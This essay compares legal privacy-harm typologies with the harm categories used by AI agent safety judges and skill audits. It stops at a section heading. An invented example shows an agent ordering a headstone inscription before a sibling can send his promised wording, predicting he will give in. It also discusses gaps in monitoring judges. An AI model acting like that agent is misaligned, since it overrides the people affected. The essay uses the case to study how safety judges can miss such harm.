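# Legal typologies of privacy harm as models for the harm categories of AI agent safety judges

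## Safety judges and the legal idea of harm

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to act through tools such as email, files, web browsers and payment services. Where a chatbot would answer a question about flights with text, an agent may find the flight, buy the ticket with the user's card and write to the hotel. These actions change things outside the conversation, and some, such as payments and sent messages, are hard to undo. Developers therefore often add a safety judge, a second model or classifier that decides whether the agent's planned or completed actions are unsafe. The judge relies on a harm list, the set of harm categories that its developers give it or train it on.

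American privacy lawyers have been making similar lists for much longer. *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (Solove, 2006) classifies sixteen activities that disturb privacy, and *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) sorts the harms that such activities cause into seven kinds. Both papers were written for courts and lawmakers. It is an open question whether their categories could also widen what a safety judge looks for, even in cases with no personal data, and answering it requires some groundwork in both privacy law and safety judging.

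### What goes into a safety judge and what comes out

A judge reads a trajectory, which is the full record of an agent's actions and of what the tools returned. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a family of openly released judges and gives the task a compact definition. A trajectory is a series of steps t₁, …, tₙ. Each step tᵢ is a pair (aᵢ, oᵢ): an action and the observation that came back. The verdict y follows one rule:

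y = unsafe if and only if Unsafe(tᵢ) is true for at least one step i.

The rule covers every step because an agent can delete the wrong folder at step four and still end with a harmless message at step nine. The judge can also give an unsafe trajectory three labels: where the risk came from, how the agent failed, and what real-world harm resulted.

The formula leaves open what makes a step unsafe, and the harm list fills that gap. The Shanghai list has ten entries: privacy, money, system security, physical health, psychological well-being, reputation and relationships, the information environment, public services, fairness, and "functional and opportunity harm", which covers agents that do their job badly. The laboratory puts the categories into the prompt when it wants labels from the judge. If it wants only "safe" or "unsafe", it leaves them out, and the list influences the judge through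 the training data instead. To make that data, the laboratory drew one category from each of the three dimensions and had models write a matching trajectory, more than 100,000 times, so no trajectory was deliberately written for a harm outside the list.

In an invented example of what can go wrong, three siblings are sharing the cost of a headstone for their mother. The eldest asks her agent to place the order this week. In the email thread, the agent finds a proposed inscription, a price that all three have accepted, and a note in which the youngest brother says he will send his own wording on Sunday. The agent predicts that he will accept the proposed inscription once the stone is cut, because recutting costs money and he dislikes quarrels. It orders the headstone with that inscription on Thursday. As the agent predicted, the brother replies "fine" to the confirmation and never raises the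 matter again.

None of the ten entries clearly fits this case. Nobody paid more than the agreed price, no data leaked, and the agent did what its user asked. A judge could stretch the psychological or the interpersonal category, but the record contains no distress and no quarrel. *AgentDoG* also counts it as a failure when an agent does not foresee the bad consequences of its plan, but this agent foresaw the consequence exactly and had no category under which it was bad. The brother lost his say in the words on his mother's grave, and a judge with the same list has no category for that loss either. A capable model might flag the order anyway, perhaps because the agent acted without enough confirmation, but how often judges do so would have to be measured.

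Two numbers measure how well a judge identifies harm. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose a judge reviews twenty trajectories, eight harmful and twelve harmless. If it flags six of the harmful ones and three of the harmless ones, its recall is 6/8, or 75%, and its false-positive rate is 3/12, or 25%. Both numbers are needed because a judge that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless for telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

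Both figures also depend on who decided which cases were harmful. If the two missed cases resemble the headstone order, and the people who labelled the test worked from the judge's own harm list, they would have marked those two cases harmless. Recall would then rise to 6/6, or 100%, and the false-positive rate would fall to 3/14, about 21%, with no change to the judge. This could happen in practice, because the Shanghai laboratory tests its judges on ATBench, a set of 250 safe and 250 unsafe trajectories whose labels follow the same taxonomy as the training data. The labelling looks careful, since four models from different families voted on each case and two researchers independently reviewed each of the 227 on which the models disagreed. But even careful labellers who follow a rubric have no reason to look for a category it lacks.

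### Injured feelings and the four torts

American privacy law began with a complaint that the law failed to recognize a kind of harm. In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the Boston lawyers Warren and Brandeis worried about gossip columns and about cameras that could take a portrait without the sitter's knowledge. They thought an invasion of privacy could cause far more suffering than a bodily injury. Yet they observed that courts would award nothing for "mere injury to the feelings" caused by an otherwise lawful act, however severe the pain or malicious the act. Libel law did not fill the gap, because it dealt with damage to a person's reputation and ignored the effect of a publication on the person's own feelings.

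Part of their argument was historical. Judges had first recognized blows and trespasses as harms, then the fear of a blow (assault), then smoke and noise (nuisance), then damage to reputation. When no category fitted, judges had sometimes stretched an existing one. For example, parents whose daughter had been seduced could sue on the fiction that they had lost her services, and the court would award damages for the injury to their feelings.

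The other part was a reading of cases on unpublished letters and works of art. Judges in these cases usually said they were protecting property, but Warren and Brandeis thought this explanation failed. In their example, a man notes in his diary that he did not dine with his wife on a certain day. Nobody who gets hold of the diary may publish the note, even reworded. The note has no literary or commercial value, so the thing worth protecting must be the domestic fact itself. From such cases they drew a general right "to be let alone". They proposed damages for injured feelings even where the plaintiff could prove no particular loss. The right did not cover matters of public interest, and they thought most spoken gossip too trifling for a court.

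Courts took up the idea slowly and for other purposes. Richards and Solove (2010), in *Prosser's Privacy Law*, recount how New York's highest court turned away a young woman whose picture a flour company had used in its advertising. The decision caused an outcry, and the state legislature then passed a statute against such uses. Georgia's supreme court accepted a claim on nearly identical facts in 1905. Hundreds of conflicting decisions followed. In 1960 William Prosser, the leading American scholar of torts (civil wrongs for which the victim can sue), reduced them to four:

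- intrusion upon a person's seclusion, solitude or private affairs
- public disclosure of embarrassing private facts
- publicity that places a person in a false light
- appropriation of a person's name or likeness for the defendant's advantage

Prosser argued that the four privacy torts protected different interests and had little in common except the name. He then wrote them into the Second Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law that most courts still consult first on this subject.

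Richards and Solove call Prosser's list of four privacy torts a mixed legacy. It gave a disorderly body of law some order and made it respectable. But they argue that it also made the law rigid, so that growth slowed after Prosser's death in 1972 and the four torts have worked poorly against the collection and trade of personal data. They attribute this in significant part to the Restatement and to Prosser's own scepticism about privacy claims. This interpretation of legal history is hard to test, but it fits the sequence of events. In 2006, Solove objected that Prosser had sorted only tort law, leaving out constitutional limits on searches, rules of evidence and many statutes.

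### Violation, harm and cognizable harm

In everyday talk about privacy, people conflate violations, harms and cognizable harms. A violation is an act that breaches someone's privacy. A harm is a setback to a person's or group's interests. A cognizable harm is one that a court accepts as a ground for legal action. Solove's 2006 list covers what he calls privacy problems. For Citron and Solove, a problem is any undesirable state of affairs, and harms are the problems that leave somebody worse off.

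They rely on the philosopher Joel Feinberg for the idea of harm. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg starts from the view that one person harms another by invading an interest, and that a person has an interest in something when he stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. Some interests are in things that everybody needs whatever their aims, such as health and enough money. Others are in long-range goals, such as raising a family, building a house or writing a book.

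A want creates an interest of this second sort only if it is deep-rooted and stable, the person has a reasonable hope of fulfilling it, and his own efforts can make a difference. A football fan who has placed no bet may badly want his team to win, but he has no stake in the match, so his disappointment if it loses does not by itself count as harm.

The brother's loss in the headstone case probably meets the definition. His wish to help choose his mother's inscription was serious enough to announce, reasonable, and within his power until Thursday. If he had only had a passing preference for another typeface, his loss would not qualify. The definition therefore covers losses that are neither physical nor financial, and gives a judge grounds for not flagging ordinary annoyances, which matters for the false-positive rate.

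Citron and Solove write that harms leave people worse off than before, but the test they quote from Feinberg's 1984 book *Harm to Others* is whether the interest is in a worse condition than it would have been without the invasion. On Wednesday the brother had no headstone to look at, and by the following week he has one at the agreed price, so a before-and-after comparison shows little wrong. The loss appears only when his situation is compared with the one in which he sent his wording on Sunday. A trajectory records what happened, so a judge that applies Feinberg's test has to work out what would have happened otherwise.

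Privacy violations and privacy harms can also occur separately. In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, the law professor Ryan Calo (2011) mostly limits privacy harm to the perception of unwanted observation and the unanticipated or coerced use of information against the person it concerns. In his example, a Peeping Tom whom nobody ever discovers violates a woman's privacy but does not harm her, because she perceives nothing and he does nothing with what he saw. A man who wrongly believes that someone is watching him suffers a real harm, even though nobody has violated his privacy.

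Under Feinberg's definition, the answer about Tom may be different. If the woman has an interest in not being seen, Tom has set it back whether or not she finds out. This matters in practice for AI agents, because people outside the conversation may never learn what an agent did involving them.

A harm can be real even if the law does not recognize it. Calo remarks that we study earthquakes even though we cannot sue tectonic plates. Wounded feelings hurt as much in 1889 as they did after courts began awarding damages for them. Citron and Solove argue that American courts still heavily favour immediate physical and financial injuries, partly through standing, which requires a plaintiff in federal court to show a concrete injury before the case is heard.

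That pressure makes privacy law a plausible place to look for categories. Its practitioners have had to name injuries that are neither physical nor financial, and to defend those names before sceptical courts. The consequences that Citron and Solove describe are often small, such as anxiety, inconvenience or a broken expectation, but spread over many people. Solove (2026) adds in *Against Privacy Essentialism* that company compliance staff, like courts, fail to recognize harms that do not fit the narrow conceptions of privacy they work with. A safety judge's role is closer to that of a compliance officer reviewing a product than to that of a court.

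Solove is defending his own taxonomy there, and his opponents have a serious point. María Angel and Calo argued in 2024 that a loosely bounded idea of privacy lets a sceptical court play down a harm by classifying it as a privacy harm when some other value is at stake. Calo had already given an example in 2011. The US Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraception on grounds of marital privacy, although the ban arguably took away something else, the basic liberty to decide whether to have children.

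## Solove's sixteen privacy problems and their use in auditing agents

Angel and Calo's complaint about loose boundaries concerns how Solove drew up his sixteen problems, which he deliberately did without first defining privacy. Most earlier theorists had looked for features that all privacy matters share and nothing else has. Solove thinks this approach produces definitions that are either too narrow or too broad. Defining privacy as secrecy excludes following a man's car through public streets for a month, because anyone could have seen the car, while defining it as being let alone includes punching someone.

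Solove took his alternative from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that games have no single feature in common. Chess and football both have a winner, and football and a child's game of throwing a ball at a wall both use a ball, but chess and the child's game share very little. The resemblances overlap, as they do among members of a family. If privacy works the same way, the problems on a list of privacy problems must resemble one another but need no common feature.

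### From court cases to categories

In 2006 Solove chose problems for his list that had achieved "a significant degree of social recognition". He looked for that recognition in history, philosophy and sociology, but mostly in law, because a statute or a judgment is concrete evidence that a society thought something worth acting on. His opening examples include a newspaper that names a rape victim, a government that points a heat sensor at a private house, and a company that markets a list of five million elderly incontinent women. Solove asks what the newspaper, the government and the company each did, whereas somebody who starts from a definition has to ask whether each case is really about privacy.

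Aggregation shows how a court case can become a category in Solove's taxonomy. In 1989 the US Supreme Court considered a request for criminal histories that the government had compiled. Anyone could find the individual records by searching enough courthouses, county archives and police stations. The Court still found a privacy interest in the compilation, because a single computerized summary is very different from scattered files. Solove calls this one of the rare American decisions to recognize the point. Most courts saw no privacy interest in anything already public, so he could not have found the problem by counting what the majority of judges protected. In 2018 the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to long-term records of people's movements in public, so in this instance the taxonomy was ahead of the law, as Solove had hoped it would be.

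In passages that Solove quotes, Angel and Calo object that social recognition offers no principled way to decide whose complaints count. They add that discrimination and algorithmic manipulation have come to count as privacy harms in just this way. Solove replies that he never meant to police what counts as a privacy problem. He accepts a new problem if it resembles the others, and he describes the list as a snapshot of something that keeps changing. This openness suits a scholar better than a developer, whose safety judge must return a verdict on every trajectory and so needs a threshold that resemblance doesn't provide. A developer could more easily borrow Solove's procedure of starting from recognized complaints and naming what caused them.

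### The sixteen problems

Three of the four groups cover the collection, processing and passing on of information. The fourth, invasion, covers direct interference with a person and need not involve information. The short definitions in the table follow a chart that Enterprivacy Consulting Group based on Solove's article. The agent actions are invented.

| Group | Problem | What it consists of | An agent action that would match |
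|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Surveillance | Watching, listening to or recording a person's activities | An agent that schedules meetings logs when each colleague is online, all week |
| Collection | Interrogation | Questioning or probing for personal information | A landlord's agent emails an applicant to ask whether she plans to have children |
| Processing | Aggregation | Combining pieces of information about a person | An agent builds a dossier on its user's blind date from court records, race results and old forum posts |
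| Processing | Identification | Linking information to a particular person | An agent works out from the phrasing who wrote an anonymous staff-survey answer |
| Processing | Insecurity | Carelessness in protecting information from leaks or improper access | An agent leaves a client's passport scan unencrypted in a temporary folder |
| Processing | Secondary use | Using information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for | An agent takes addresses gathered for wedding invitations and sends them adverts for the user's shop |
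| Processing | Exclusion | Failing to let a person know what others hold about her and take part in its handling | An agent scores tenants' reliability from their emails and gives them no way to see or correct the score |
| Dissemination | Breach of confidentiality | Breaking a promise to keep information confidential | An agent forwards to the whole team a message that the user had promised to keep to himself |
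| Dissemination | Disclosure | Revealing true information that affects a person's safety or how others judge her | An agent tells a customer that the technician missed the visit because of a court date |
| Dissemination | Exposure | Revealing a person's nudity, grief or bodily functions | An agent puts a photograph from a hospital bed into an office birthday slideshow |
| Dissemination | Increased accessibility | Making information easier for others to reach | An agent turns a club's paper membership list into a searchable web page |
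| Dissemination | Blackmail | Threatening to disclose information | An agent tells a contractor that his wife will hear of his affair unless he lowers his price |
| Dissemination | Appropriation | Using a person's identity for someone else's ends | An agent signs a colleague's name to a product endorsement |
| Dissemination | Distortion | Spreading false or misleading information about a person | An agent tells a recruiter that a candidate was sacked when she had resigned |
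| Invasion | Intrusion | Disturbing a person's tranquillity or solitude | An agent rings a neighbour eleven times in one evening about a parking space |
| Invasion | Decisional interference | Intruding into a person's decisions about her private affairs | An agent cancels its user's fertility appointment because it judges the clinic too expensive |

Each entry describes an activity, whether or not it injures anyone. The folder with the passport scan may never be opened, and the blind date may never learn of the dossier. This suits a safety judge because a trajectory is a record of actions, so the judge can often find the activity there directly but would have to predict most injuries. However, knowing the activity is not enough to decide whether the agent should stop. An agent that checks the camera in a toddler's bedroom and one that logs colleagues' hours are both watching someone. Solove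 grants that surveillance has benefits as well as problems, and he wants lawmakers to weigh them. A judge that flagged every match with the table would have a very high false-positive rate.

Fourteen of the sixteen problems also presuppose some kind of information about a person. When an agent mishandles a purchase or a shared decision, only the two invasion problems, intrusion and decisional interference, really apply. The headstone order comes closest to decisional interference, since the agent settled a family matter that the brother had said he would help to settle. The fit is imperfect because American lawyers developed the idea mostly around state limits on choices such as contraception, and an inscription three siblings share may not be any one sibling's private affair. Still, decisional interference is a better match than anything on the Shanghai laboratory's ten-item list.

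### Bartow's objection

In *A Feeling of Unease About Privacy Law*, published the same year as the taxonomy, the law professor Ann Bartow (2006) complained that it had "too much doctrine, and not enough dead bodies". She wrote that Solove describes the harm in category after category as unease or a chilling effect on behaviour, and that he spends more effort on how a violation comes about than on what it does to people. She wanted consequences that would grip a reader, such as patients who avoid medical tests because they do not trust the clinic to keep the results private, or people who lose credit, a job or a home over a health problem. She also wanted an answer to sceptics who suspect that anyone deterred by being identifiable was probably up to no good.

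Bartow also complained that the categories overlap. Identity theft involves both insecurity and secondary use, and she found the line between disclosure and breach of confidentiality unconvincing. She expected cautious lawyers to plead every category that might apply. An AI judge with all sixteen problems in its prompt may likewise flag every category that might apply, because a model that looks for a matching category will usually find one.

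Part of the objection doesn't account for the list's purpose. The list covers problems, which are broader than harms as Citron and Solove later defined the two terms, so it includes cases with no identifiable victim. Solove argues that surveillance, for example, discourages lawful activities such as reading or speaking freely and gives the watcher power that he may abuse. The watcher has that power once the cameras are installed, even if he never uses it. Solove also holds, in a passage quoted in the blog post *A Privacy Taxonomy by Daniel Solove* (2018), that privacy protects the individual for the sake of society. If so, the damage need not include a large loss to any one person.

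This defends the scope of the list but doesn't answer Bartow's main point. After identifying a problem, a court still has to decide how bad it is, and so does a safety judge choosing whether to stop an agent or let it continue. The sixteen names give little help with that decision. Solove's later work with Citron on seven kinds of harm supplies much of what Bartow asked for.

### Sorting AI incidents with the taxonomy

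Computer scientists later also used the list to sort cases. In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied how AI changes privacy risks, using Solove's taxonomy as a baseline for the risks that existed before modern AI. They drew their cases from a public repository of AI incidents curated by journalism professionals. Of its 1,049 cases, 364 had a privacy label. The researchers read all 364 and kept the 310 in which a deployed AI product had put people's privacy at risk. They then checked a random tenth of the unlabelled cases and found privacy risks in 11 of those 69, which brought the total to 321 incidents from 2012 to 2023.

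Lee and colleagues turned Solove's sixteen problems into twelve categories. They merged appropriation into distortion because the two always occurred together in their cases, as when someone uses a voice generator to make a celebrity appear to make racist remarks. They added a category called phrenology or physiognomy for systems that claim to read traits such as sexual orientation from a face or voice. The final list does not include interrogation, breach of confidentiality, blackmail or decisional interference. Surveillance was the most common risk, with 150 incidents, followed by identification with 124. Lee and colleagues judged that AI had created or worsened the risk in 298 of the 321 incidents, or 92.8%.

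The study showed that trained coders can apply most of the taxonomy to real AI cases with modest changes. The missing categories are harder to interpret because the repository contains incidents that journalists noticed, many of which concern cameras, face recognition and training data. Newspapers would seldom report on an assistant that quietly makes a choice on someone's behalf. The incidents also mostly predate agents that book, buy and send things, so the absence of decisional interference is weak evidence that AI systems do not cause it.

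### How SkillPrivus audits a skill

In *SkillPrivus*, Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues (2026) at the University of Notre Dame and IBM Research applied the taxonomy to agents themselves. They audit skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code that give an AI assistant a new ability. Users decide whether to install a skill based on a short description. SkillPrivus analyzes the package before installation, without running it. It looks for skills that do the advertised job but handle personal data in ways the job does not warrant, with no attacker involved.

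One of the skills offers to let users "talk to your Apple Health data". It reads workouts and heart-rate records on the user's machine, as anyone would expect, but it also sends the user's health questions to an outside company that the description doesn't name. The audit reaches a finding about such a skill in four steps.

SkillPrivus first screens out any skill package that doesn't handle information about a person. The researchers collected 726 skills from public marketplaces, community repositories and the official collections of Anthropic and NVIDIA. Screening removed 118, and another 45 had malformed files that prevented a complete analysis, which left 563.

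Next, the system breaks each remaining skill into data moves. A data move is a triple m = (k, τ, e), where k is one of five operations (read, infer, save, send, delete), τ is the type of information, and e is the evidence, which consists of the file, the lines, and any earlier code that the values in those lines depend on. For instructions in plain English, the evidence is the passage. The system is meant to record every move, harmless or doubtful, in the same ledger. The Apple Health skill yields 25 moves, and all 563 skills yield 22,158.

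The third step is the judgement, for which the researchers rely on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy. On this account, information is private or public only relative to a setting, and a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting it came from. If a patient tells her doctor that she is depressed, the doctor may pass this on to a specialist. Telling her employer would break the norm, even if the employer guarded the information as carefully as the hospital would. A description of a flow must therefore state five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the conditions under which it is shared.

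SkillPrivus fills in these five parameters for every move and adds some context, such as the domain (health, finance and so on), how sensitive the data is, and whether the skill asks for consent. A language model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, then states what the norm would be and compares the move with it. If N(claim) is the set of flows that the skill's description warrants and N(domain) the set that the domain conventionally allows, then a flow φ is acceptable only when

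φ ∈ N(claim) ∩ N(domain).

Requiring both conditions keeps a developer from excusing everything with a broad description. A skill's description could state that it uploads medical records to a public page, but the move would still fail the domain condition. Under a further rule, credentials, another person's confidences and data in the specially protected categories of European law must stay on the user's machine unless the skill explicitly requires consent. A move can depart from the norm in five ways: the wrong recipient, the wrong type of information, a wrong done to another person whose data it is, excessive access, or the derivation of a new sensitive attribute. If the evidence is inconclusive, the system marks the move incomplete. In clear-cut cases, a few fixed checks override the model.

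The system uses Solove's taxonomy only in the last step. It gives each flagged move one label, the most specific that applies among those eligible for that kind of departure. The label never changes the verdict. In the Apple Health skill, for example, the model flagged the transfer of health questions to the unnamed company before the system labeled it secondary use.

SkillPrivus uses contextual integrity to detect problems and then uses Solove's sixteen categories to describe them, so the categories do not widen what it looks for. Testing whether they raise recall would require running the same judge with and without them, which Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues did not do. Screening also limits the audit to personal data, so it does not test other kinds of cases.

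### What the audit flagged

The system flagged 2,144 of the 22,158 moves (9.7%), and 307 of the 563 skills (54.5%) contained at least one flagged move. The type of information was at fault in 54.2% of the flagged moves, and the recipient was at fault in 33.7%. Exclusion was the most frequent label, with 1,156 moves (53.9%), followed by secondary use with 552 (25.7%). Breach of confidentiality, increased accessibility and disclosure each accounted for less than 7%.

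Some of these skills had already passed a security check by NVIDIA, which scans the skills in its verified catalogue for vulnerabilities and malicious intent and signs them before publication. SkillPrivus flagged 24 of the 37 such skills in the comparison. NVIDIA's scan is meant to detect attackers, and a skill can share too much data with an ordinary company without an attacker being involved, so these flags do not mean the scan failed. The result suggests that security and privacy reviews need to check for different things.

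Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that their prevalence figures depend on the model that does the judging. Of the same 37 skills, gpt-oss-120b flagged 24 and GPT-5 flagged 18. Both models flagged 15 of the skills, and neither flagged ten. The relative difference was larger for individual data moves, with gpt-oss-120b flagging 7.26% of the moves it extracted and GPT-5 flagging 2.66%. The models largely agreed on which skills contained the most data moves, but much less on which contained the most violations.

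The figure for whole skills is also sensitive to small errors, because one flagged move is enough to flag a skill and skills have about 39 moves on average. If every skill had exactly 39 moves, none of them violations, and the judge wrongly flagged 2% of moves at random, it would flag 1 − 0.98³⁹, or about 55%, of the skills. This is not an estimate of how many flags are wrong, since real errors cluster and SkillPrivus flagged far more than 2% of moves. But the 54.5% is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, which the study does not give because the researchers did not treat any set of human labels as the truth.

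SkillPrivus analyzes what a skill would do, so even a correct flag may concern an instruction that a particular user never triggers. The paper therefore calls its findings potential violations. It goes too far when it concludes that the descriptions of 54.5% of the skills understated what the skills do, since by its own rules a practice can break the norms of its domain even if the skill's description discloses it accurately.

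### Testing the verdicts against people

To check SkillPrivus's verdicts, the researchers chose 21 skills that a general reader could follow, which produced 311 distinct data flows. Three doctoral students in science and technology subjects each marked every flow as a violation, appropriate, or impossible to resolve. They saw the skill's description, the evidence and the flow as SkillPrivus had reconstructed it, but not its verdict. Pairs of students agreed on 83.4% of the flows on average, and SkillPrivus agreed with a student on 83.2%.

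These percentages look nearly identical, but raw agreement is a poor guide when most cases are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if each rater had assigned the same number of flags at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

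Suppose two raters review 100 moves and each flags 15, with seven flags in common. Both then pass 77 moves and they disagree about 16, so they agree on 84%. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.85 × 0.85 (both pass) plus 0.15 × 0.15 (both flag), or 0.745. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.745) / 0.255, or about 0.37. If each rater had flagged half of the moves, pₑ would have been 0.5, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. The low kappa in the example still reflects real disagreement, since each rater confirmed only seven of the other's 15 flags.

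In this example, a judge that never flags anything has even higher raw agreement, matching either rater on 85% of the moves, but its kappa is 0. An agreement of 83.2% therefore does not by itself show that an auditor can find violations.

Kappa was 0.478 for agreement among the students and 0.346 for agreement between SkillPrivus and the students. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues attribute these modest values to the fact that almost all moves are appropriate and to real disagreement among people about the borderline ones. Both explanations are plausible, but the skew toward appropriate moves cannot easily explain the gap between the two values, because the students and the system judged the same moves. SkillPrivus agrees with the students more than chance would predict, but somewhat less than another student would. The claim that it comes close to the human ceiling holds for the raw percentages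 but less well for kappa.

The human side of the comparison also has weaknesses. The students spent about two hours each, or about 23 seconds per move. They did not have to find the moves in the code, so the test does not show what extraction missed. Three people from similar backgrounds are also a narrow sample of opinion about what a health app may do.

The two coders in the incident study by Lee and colleagues reached an average kappa of 0.94. They had trained on the same codebook and settled their disagreements before the final check, and they were identifying the risks in incidents already chosen for their privacy risk. The students, by contrast, had to decide whether anything was wrong. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results fit the idea that people find it easier to name a privacy problem than to agree that one exists.

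### Where the labels had to bend

SkillPrivus uses Solove's list with three changes, each of which affects how much readers can conclude from the label counts. The largest change is to exclusion, which Solove defines as the failure to let people know what data others hold about them and take part in its handling. In SkillPrivus's results, exclusion means that a skill reads or keeps more data than its description discloses. The two meanings overlap, since a user who is never told of a practice cannot object to it. But the SkillPrivus label no longer covers whether people have a say in how their data is handled, so a reader who sees that 53.9% of flags are exclusion could easily suppose that the audit had found people shut out of decisions about their own records.

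The label may also add little to the verdict. Exclusion accounts for 53.9% of flagged moves, and faults in the type of information account for 54.2%. In the Apple Health skill, all eight moves with the wrong type of information were labeled exclusion, and all three with the wrong recipient were labeled secondary use. If the pattern holds across the other skills, the most common label mostly repeats in legal terms what the judge had already found.

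The labelling is also inconsistent. The Apple Health skill sends an access key to the outside company, and this transfer accounts for six of its eleven flagged moves. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues call the transfer secondary use in one worked example and exclusion in another. If they had used the first label throughout, the skill would have nine cases of secondary use and two of exclusion, instead of three and eight. Bartow warned in 2006 about blurred lines between the categories, and this transfer is an example. Whether it deserves six flags is also debatable. If the company issued the key, sending it back is how the program logs in, and the real fault is that the skill's description never mentions the company.

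The second change is a new category, inference, for skills that derive a sensitive attribute the task did not call for. Solove's aggregation is similar but requires several pieces of information, whereas a model can draw a conclusion from one. The addition is sensible and resembles the category that Lee and colleagues had to add for judgements based on faces and voices. Yet in the researchers' own example, a skill searches a user's browsing history and works out what type of device they have. The judging model recorded the device type as not sensitive, and the skill still received the inference label. Researchers who start from complaints, such as those reported in surveys, might define the category differently.

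Finally, the researchers dropped four problems because code alone cannot reveal them. Whether storage is insecure depends on the computer that runs the skill. Blackmail would be a later act by whoever ends up with the data. Intrusion and decisional interference depend on a person's solitude and private choices, and a package of code contains no information about either. Dropping these problems is reasonable for an audit before installation, but it also removes both problems that can arise without personal data, including the one closest to the headstone order.

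A safety judge that reads trajectories has more evidence than a reviewer who reads only files. The code of the eldest sister's email tool would not show anything about an inscription, but the trajectory contains the brother's promise to send his own wording on Sunday and an order placed on Thursday. Neither study's categories include decisional interference, in one case because it did not appear in the incidents and in the other because the researchers looked only at files. These omissions are not a reason to leave it out of a judge's harm list, and neither study measures how well a judge would recognize it.

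## Citron and Solove's seven kinds of harm

In Part V of *Privacy Harms*, Citron and Solove sort the consequences of privacy violations into seven kinds of harm: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship. Bartow had complained that privacy scholarship had too few dead bodies. Part V opens with the murder of the actress Rebecca Schaeffer by a stalker, after a private investigator got her home address from California's motor vehicle records.

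The seven harms do not correspond one-to-one with Solove's sixteen problems, because one activity can cause several harms and different activities can cause the same harm. For example, a stalker may find his victim because a friend disclosed her address or because a company secured its files poorly, and her injury is the same either way.

A trajectory seldom shows the harm itself, so a safety judge would have to infer it from other facts, which differ by kind of harm.

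### Body, money, reputation and peace of mind

Physical harms are bodily injury and death. In a New Hampshire case that Citron and Solove describe, Liam Youens paid a data broker to find out where Amy Boyer worked. The broker hired someone to phone Boyer and trick her into revealing the address, and Youens went there and killed her. The state's supreme court held that brokers must take reasonable care before they pass on such information. A log of the broker's work would have contained a request, a phone call and an address, but nothing violent. An observer would have needed to know something about Youens, or at least that stalkers sometimes use these services, to see the danger.

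Economic harms are losses of money or of the value of something. Identity theft is a clear example. Citron and Solove would also count the hours a victim spends proving that a debt is not hers, though they found no privacy case in which a court had recognized lost time. In a harder case, cardholders sued American Express for turning their spending habits into marketing profiles. The court decided that the cardholders had lost no value because the company's sorting had created the value of the lists. An observer therefore needs to know what something was worth to the person and often what happens to it later. For example, a shop that prints too many digits of a credit card number on a receipt costs the customer nothing until a thief finds the receipt.

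Reputational harms damage a person's standing in the community, and she can lose business, a job or friends as a result. LinkedIn took users' email contacts without permission and repeatedly invited those contacts to connect. The users sued because their acquaintances might think the users had sent the invitations themselves. To detect this harm, an observer has to know who received a message and what the recipient would conclude about the apparent sender.

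Citron and Solove also count false records as reputational harm, even when no outsider has read them. They compare such records to a house where a guest has thrown all the clothes and books on the floor. The comparison is apt, but it illustrates a broader harm than damage to reputation, because the owner suffers from the mess even if nobody else sees it.

Psychological harms have two subtypes. Emotional distress covers painful feelings such as fear and humiliation, and disturbance covers interruptions to a person's peace. For distress, Citron and Solove cite a US government survey of identity theft victims in 2012. About 36% reported moderate or severe distress. Only 4% reported significant problems with family or friends and about 1% at work or school, so looking for those problems alone would have missed most of the distressed victims.

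The typical disturbance is an unwanted sales call. Disturbance is easier to detect than distress, because a log can record how often the phone rang, when, and whether the person had asked the caller to stop. Detecting distress usually requires a report from the person or a good guess about how such a person would feel. Repetition matters for both. The people surveyed for *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) mostly reported harms that build up into fatigue and distress.

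One act can cause more than one kind of harm. Doxing, which means publishing someone's personal details so that others can find and harass her, creates a risk of physical injury and fear of that injury. Citron and Solove count both as harms.

### Six ways to lose a choice

Autonomy harms interfere with a person's ability to make her own choices. Somebody either denies her the freedom to decide or lets her believe she is deciding freely when she is not. Citron and Solove divide these harms into six subtypes, and the examples in the table come from their article.

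| Subtype | What happens to the choice | Example | What an observer would have to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Somebody puts undue pressure on it | A clinic refuses treatment unless the patient provides data for marketing, which US health privacy law forbids | What it would have cost the person to refuse |
| Manipulation | Somebody influences it unduly, often without the person noticing | Cambridge Analytica used personal data to influence voters in the 2016 US election and the Brexit vote | How the person would have decided without the influence |
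| Failure to inform | The person lacks information that she needs to make it | An employer runs a background check on a job applicant and does not give her the report | What the person did not know while she could still have acted on it |
| Thwarted expectations | Somebody acts against it or breaks a promise behind it | A bank sells customers' data in violation of its own privacy policy | What the person had chosen, or what others had promised her |
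| Lack of control | The person cannot make it | A cable company keeps customers' data that the law requires it to delete | Which decisions the person had a right to make |
| Chilling effects | The person gives up something lawful out of fear | The dating app Grindr shared users' HIV status with analytics firms, and some users said they would no longer state it on any dating app | What the person would have done without the fear |

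Citron and Solove call manipulation one of the most common autonomy harms in consumer privacy, though they admit that the line between manipulation and acceptable influence is contestable. They draw on work by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who hold that persuasion leaves a person free to choose while coercion takes the choice away. Coerced people almost always know it, but manipulated people may never find out, and an observer who waits for complaints will miss those who don't.

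Chilling effects are hard to observe because they consist of things people don't do, such as sending a message or attending a meeting. The effect became visible in the Grindr case because users told journalists what they planned to stop doing. A trajectory would contain the data transfer but not what users later stopped doing because of it.

### Discrimination and relationships

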